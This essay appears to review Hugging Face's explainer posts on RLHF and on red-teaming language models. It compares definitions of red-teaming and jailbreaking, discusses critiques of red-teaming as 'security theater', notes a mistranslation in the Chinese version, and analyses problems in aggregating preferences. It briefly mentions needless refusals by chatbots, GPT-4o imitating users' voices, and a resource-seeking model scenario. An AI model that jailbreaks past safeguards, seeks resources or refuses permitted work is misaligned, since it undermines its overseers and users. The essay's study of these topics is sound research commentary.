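Methods for red-teaming critical threat scenarios now exist, but mostly inside the large developers, which keep the sensitive results private. The post also asked for research into the balance between evasiveness and helpfulness, including the best combinations developers could achieve. Researchers have since built tests for needless refusals. The right balance remains a matter of judgement, since people disagree about which requests a chatbot should refuse.

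Collaboration on red-teaming has made less progress than the authors hoped. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) records that Hugging Face was among the companies that opened models to attack at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023. But cost still keeps smaller organisations out. Anthropic had spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers alone, and at least ten times that including engineers and computing. Late in 2024, Ahmad and colleagues warned that organisations with fewer resources might not manage OpenAI's kind of red-teaming at scale.

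### What counts as red-teaming

Readers may well remember the post's claim that jailbreaking is "another term for red-teaming". The rest of the sentence limits this to cases where someone manipulates a model into breaking its rules, but it still confuses red-teaming, which is a test, with jailbreaking, which is a technique. Someone who talks a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer just because they want the answer has jailbroken it without evaluating it. Red-teaming can also happen without jailbreaking, as when Anthropic's crowdworkers made 5,152 attacks on plain language models, which had no safety training to get around.

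Red-teaming and jailbreaking often go together. Anthropic taught its biosecurity experts to jailbreak its models so they could find out what information the models held. But by the time of the contest described in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, the organisers wanted entrants to find major flaws in a model instead of one-off jailbreaks.

Official and industry definitions of red-teaming are broader than the post's. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, described red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" to find an AI system's weaknesses, often done with its developers. It covered unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also calls for a structured process, and includes the data and infrastructure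 around a model. The post is mainly about writing prompts and reading the answers. That was a sensible place for a newcomer to start, but it leaves out other attacks, such as tampering with the training data.

Feffer and colleagues think even the executive order's definition is too vague to be useful in regulation, because it leaves open who should test, for what, and what should happen afterwards. They examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found little in common. Some testers were specialists who worked for months, while others were crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. They argue that offering red-teaming as the answer to every worry about safety, as a company might, comes close to "security theater", precautions that reassure people without protecting them.

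The criticism is fair, though Feffer and colleagues could see only what companies had published. It also applies to the last step of the post's argument, where the post's authors say briefly that developers generally train on the results. Outsiders often can't tell whether developers did this or whether it worked. Data & Society points out that finding weaknesses is of little use without a plan and the money to deal with them. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) goes further, arguing that the public should have a say in evaluating harms and that this evaluation should go beyond testing systems companies have already built.

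Feffer and colleagues would keep red-teaming and use it alongside audits and impact assessments. In every exercise they studied, it had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. OpenAI and DeepMind likewise describe it as one tool among several. It is probably most useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to measure. People testing GPT-4o, for example, noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice in its replies. OpenAI then built automatic checks for departures from the approved voices, which it could rerun without the testers.

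## How the posts spread the vocabulary of alignment

Other people had coined almost all of the terms that the two Hugging Face posts explained. Many readers came across those terms in a course, a podcast or a reprint rather than on the company's blog.

The RLHF post is one of four main resources in *Reinforcement learning from human (or AI) feedback*, a unit in BlueDot Impact's online course on AI alignment. The others are a video about an OpenAI experiment that went wrong, Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI (a method in which a model judges answers against written principles), and a critical survey of RLHF by Stephen Casper and colleagues. Three of the research papers on the post's reading list appear only among the unit's 13 optional resources, so a student could easily learn the method from the explainer alone. BlueDot also released a 22-minute podcast recording of the post on 19 July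 2024.

At Stanford, the post seems to have served as a guide to the literature. Yang's *Learning from Human Feedback*, slides for a course on language technology, credits Lambert and links to the post's list of further reading. Storch's notes, also titled *Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), cover what was probably the same lecture, on 17 April 2023, but they list only two research papers and OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT as readings, and not the post. Self-taught writers also used the post. A Chinese-language blog entry, *The Basic Knowledge of RLHF (Reinforce Learning with Human Feedback)* (2024), lists it first among its references and works through the PPO formula that Lambert and his co-authors had left to other guides.

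Lambert kept teaching the subject. In Interconnects' *RLHF learning resources in 2024*, he says he learned the topic with the RLHF post. He made the list because he still found little to recommend beyond "often confusing research papers". It includes a July 2023 tutorial at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in which a colleague from the data company Toloka AI spent an hour on how to collect human feedback.

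All this shows that people used the RLHF post, but not that they needed it to learn the vocabulary. ChatGPT had made many people curious about RLHF, the original papers were free to read, and other explainers soon appeared. TechTalks' *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?* (2023) came out less than six weeks after the post, and Chip Huyen's guide, which BlueDot lists as optional, also reached a wide audience.

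A better test of the post's influence is whether later writers copied something peculiar to it, such as starting the three steps with pretraining instead of OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning. Real Python's glossary entry *reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)* follows OpenAI's order and credits InstructGPT with making the method popular. Lambert's own textbook also follows OpenAI's order. In Manning's preview of the book, the first step is to train a model to follow instructions. On this point at least, the InstructGPT paper had more lasting influence than the post.

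The red-teaming post left fewer traces, but OODA Loop clearly adopted its definition of red-teaming as a working definition for language models. OODA Loop's staff and contributors had worked on hundreds of red teams, for threats as varied as infectious disease and attacks on nuclear power plants. It copied the post's misleading sentence about jailbreaking. It also wrongly said that the Hugging Face team "is working on" the "future directions" listed at the end of the post, which the team had hoped other people would help with.

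It is harder to tell whether official documents borrowed from the post. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, defines red teaming as an "evaluation method that seeks to find vulnerabilities in GenAI models", which is very close to the post's "form of evaluation that elicits model vulnerabilities". But "evaluation" and "vulnerabilities" are standard words in machine learning and computer security, and two writers could easily have combined them independently.

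### A missing word in Chinese

A Chinese translation of the red-teaming post reversed one of its findings. innovation64 submitted the translation, *Upload red-teaming-cn.md*, to a community repository on Hugging Face. The English post reports "overall low agreement" among people on what counts as a successful attack, but the Chinese version says that people broadly agree. The translator seems to have dropped the word "low".

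This reverses one of the post's more important warnings. Anthropic's raters agreed only weakly, so a count of successful attacks depends a good deal on who counts them. Someone who read only the Chinese version would trust such counts more than the evidence justifies.

Other errors come from choosing the wrong sense of a word:

| English post | Meaning of the uploaded Chinese |
|---|---|
| agency with "physical outcomes" | agents with medical outputs |
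| "give a mean word that begins with X" | give an average word that begins with X |
| "Generative Discriminator", part of the full name of GeDi | a generative person who discriminates |
| "helpful, honest, and harmless" | helpful, faithful and harmless |

The last of these could mislead someone without looking odd, because a faithful assistant, unlike an honest one, might lie on its user's behalf. The translation improves on the original in one place. The English calls jailbreaking "another term for red-teaming", while the Chinese calls it another red-teaming term, which is closer to the truth.

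Two sentences of the upload are still in English, so it was probably a draft that reviewers may have corrected before publication. The translator took care over the title word. In a separate discussion, innovation64, in *[glossary] red-teaming-红色团队*, suggested leaving the noun "red-teaming" in English and translating the verb as 渗透, "infiltrate". Chinese security specialists already had a word for a red team, 红队, which the same discussion cites, so keeping the English noun made an old practice look new, though it avoided a clumsy translation.

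### Where five of the terms came from

**Reward model.** Reinforcement learning has always used rewards, and researchers were building systems that learned them from people long before chatbots. The reading list in Hugging Face's RLHF post goes back to TAMER, a 2008 system by Knox and Stone in which people scored an agent's actions as it worked. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind learned rewards from people's choices between clips of Atari play. In the RLHF post, the model's score "should numerically represent the human preference", and Real Python still defines the term in much the same way. The term now also covers process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning rather than the whole answer. Latent Space's *RLHF 201*, a January 2024 podcast interview with Lambert, includes notes on them.

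**Preference model** was Anthropic's usual name for the reward model, and the RLHF post uses the two names interchangeably. In the notes to the Latent Space interview, however, the preference model measures how much better one answer is than another, while the reward model provides the signal for how far to change the policy. In the standard method, a single network does both.

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. The RLHF post quotes the phrase and attributes it to Anthropic, but doesn't explain it. The red-teaming post describes a helpful model as one that follows instructions and a harmless model as one that is at least "less likely to enable harm". Neither post explains what honesty requires of a chatbot, although it is arguably the hardest of the three to train, since a labeller may prefer a confident falsehood to an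 admission of ignorance. By 2024, Latent Space introduced its interview by asking how a model becomes a "helpful, honest, harmless chat assistant", without saying where the phrase came from.

The post mentions only the military origin of the term "red teaming", but *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* also traces it to cybersecurity and observes that it has "taken on a life of its own". Usage has become more precise in some respects. Ofcom distinguishes red teaming, in which testers change their prompts in response to what they find, from benchmark tests, which use the same prompts for every model. It also makes acting on the findings one of red teaming's four stages. Ofcom is more optimistic than the post about small organisations, and thinks most could afford some useful version. Still, it found no consensus on how to do red teaming or what should come of it. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*,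 which draws on a December 2024 workshop, likewise concludes that evaluation methods have not kept up with AI.

The oldest concern behind the word "alignment" is that a very capable machine might pursue the wrong goals. *Large Language Model Alignment* (Xiong, 2023), a Chinese survey, bases the need for alignment on two theses from that tradition. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as money or computing power. The red-teaming post's scenario of a model that seeks resources comes from the same line of thought. But the post also refers to models "fine-tuned for safety and alignment", as if alignment were a product of ordinary training.

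People still use "alignment" to mean different things. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean that AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and divides this into robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)* (Cho, 2023), a set of notes for a university course, describes training that makes a model "more aligned with the user's intent". These meanings can conflict. A chatbot that writes a convincing scam email on request follows its user's intent, but few people would say it respects human values.

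### Preferences and "complex human values"

The RLHF post used "align" in the more ambitious sense. Its introduction credits RLHF with letting developers "begin to align" a language model with "complex human values". The method uses a large number of choices between answers, and inferring anyone's values from those choices requires several assumptions.

Lambert became a critic of this step. In the Latent Space interview he said that calling something a preference model is "a little annoying", because nothing in the model's design reflects what a preference is. He compared it with robotics, his earlier field, where an engineer who trains a model of how a robot moves can hope that it mirrors real physics. He did not know what the equivalent would be for a chatbot, or what he would want it to be "in a fair way". He made a similar point about the written principles that Anthropic uses to train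 Claude, saying that the training leads the model to prioritise them but doesn't mean that it believes them.

The interview draws on *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, a paper by Lambert, Thomas Gilbert and Tom Zick that lists the assumptions one must accept to believe in RLHF. These include that preferences exist and can be measured, which some economists dispute; that choices between pairs reveal them; and that developers can combine the choices of many different people. Lambert supports the first assumption with the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem, which shows that if a person's choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, that person acts as if maximising the average value of some numerical utility. Lambert describes the theorem loosely, as if it also covered different people, but it concerns a single person and so doesn't support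 the assumption that different people's choices can be combined.

That assumption can fail even when every labeller is perfectly consistent. Suppose three labellers rank answers A, B and C:

- the first prefers A to B and B to C;
- the second prefers B to C and C to A;
- the third prefers C to A and A to B.

Two of the three labellers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The loss from the RLHF recipe is lowest when all three answers get the same score. The reward model would then represent the group as indifferent, although everyone in it has a definite opinion. Hiring more labellers with the same mixture of views would not change the result.

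In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper and colleagues argue more generally that a single reward function cannot represent a society whose members disagree. Interconnects describes the survey as a critique written mostly from the standpoint of AI safety. Researchers have found other gaps between people's choices and their preferences. In a talk reported in CHAI's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024), Rachel Freedman, a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, warned that developers may wrongly assume that people always choose from the same set of options. She also discussed problems that arise when feedback comes from several people.

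The RLHF post says only that developers can "begin" to align models, and it has a section on limitations. It warns that models trained this way still produce harmful or false text without any sign of uncertainty, that human data is expensive, and that work on such a human problem will never reach "a clear final line". It also mentions that annotators often disagree, "adding a substantial potential variance to the training data without ground truth". The word "variance" treats disagreement as noise that more data could average out, but "without ground truth" implies that there may be no right answer. The post doesn't follow this up, and a newcomer would probably have taken the problem to be one of quality and cost.

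BlueDot Impact gives its students both the RLHF post and the critical survey by Casper and colleagues. The *AI Safety Fundamentals* episode list shows that BlueDot released recordings of the two on the same day. In its introduction to the recording of the post, BlueDot asks listeners to find the parts of RLHF that correspond to a "values coach" and a "coherence coach" in the course video, presumably the reward model and the KL penalty. The name "values coach" is memorable, but it implies that preferences can stand in for values, which Casper and colleagues question.

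### The textbook

Lambert's fuller account is a textbook, usually called the RLHF Book, which he has published online in drafts since 2024 and which Manning publishes in print. It treats RLHF as one part of post-training and makes more modest claims for the method than the post did. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* now defines RLHF as a way "to incorporate human information into AI systems". Its training overview chapter describes what is maximised as a "proxy reward for human preferences", which implies that the reward can differ from the preferences themselves, a gap the post passed over. The accompanying course is just as restrained. *Lecture 1* illustrates what changed with ChatGPT by citing direct, conversational answers, a concise and helpful style, and a product that people could use every day.

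The post described RLHF as beginning to align models with human values. The book's introduction still mentions human values, but it raises the problem of how to "map the complexities of human values and objectives" into the systems people use.
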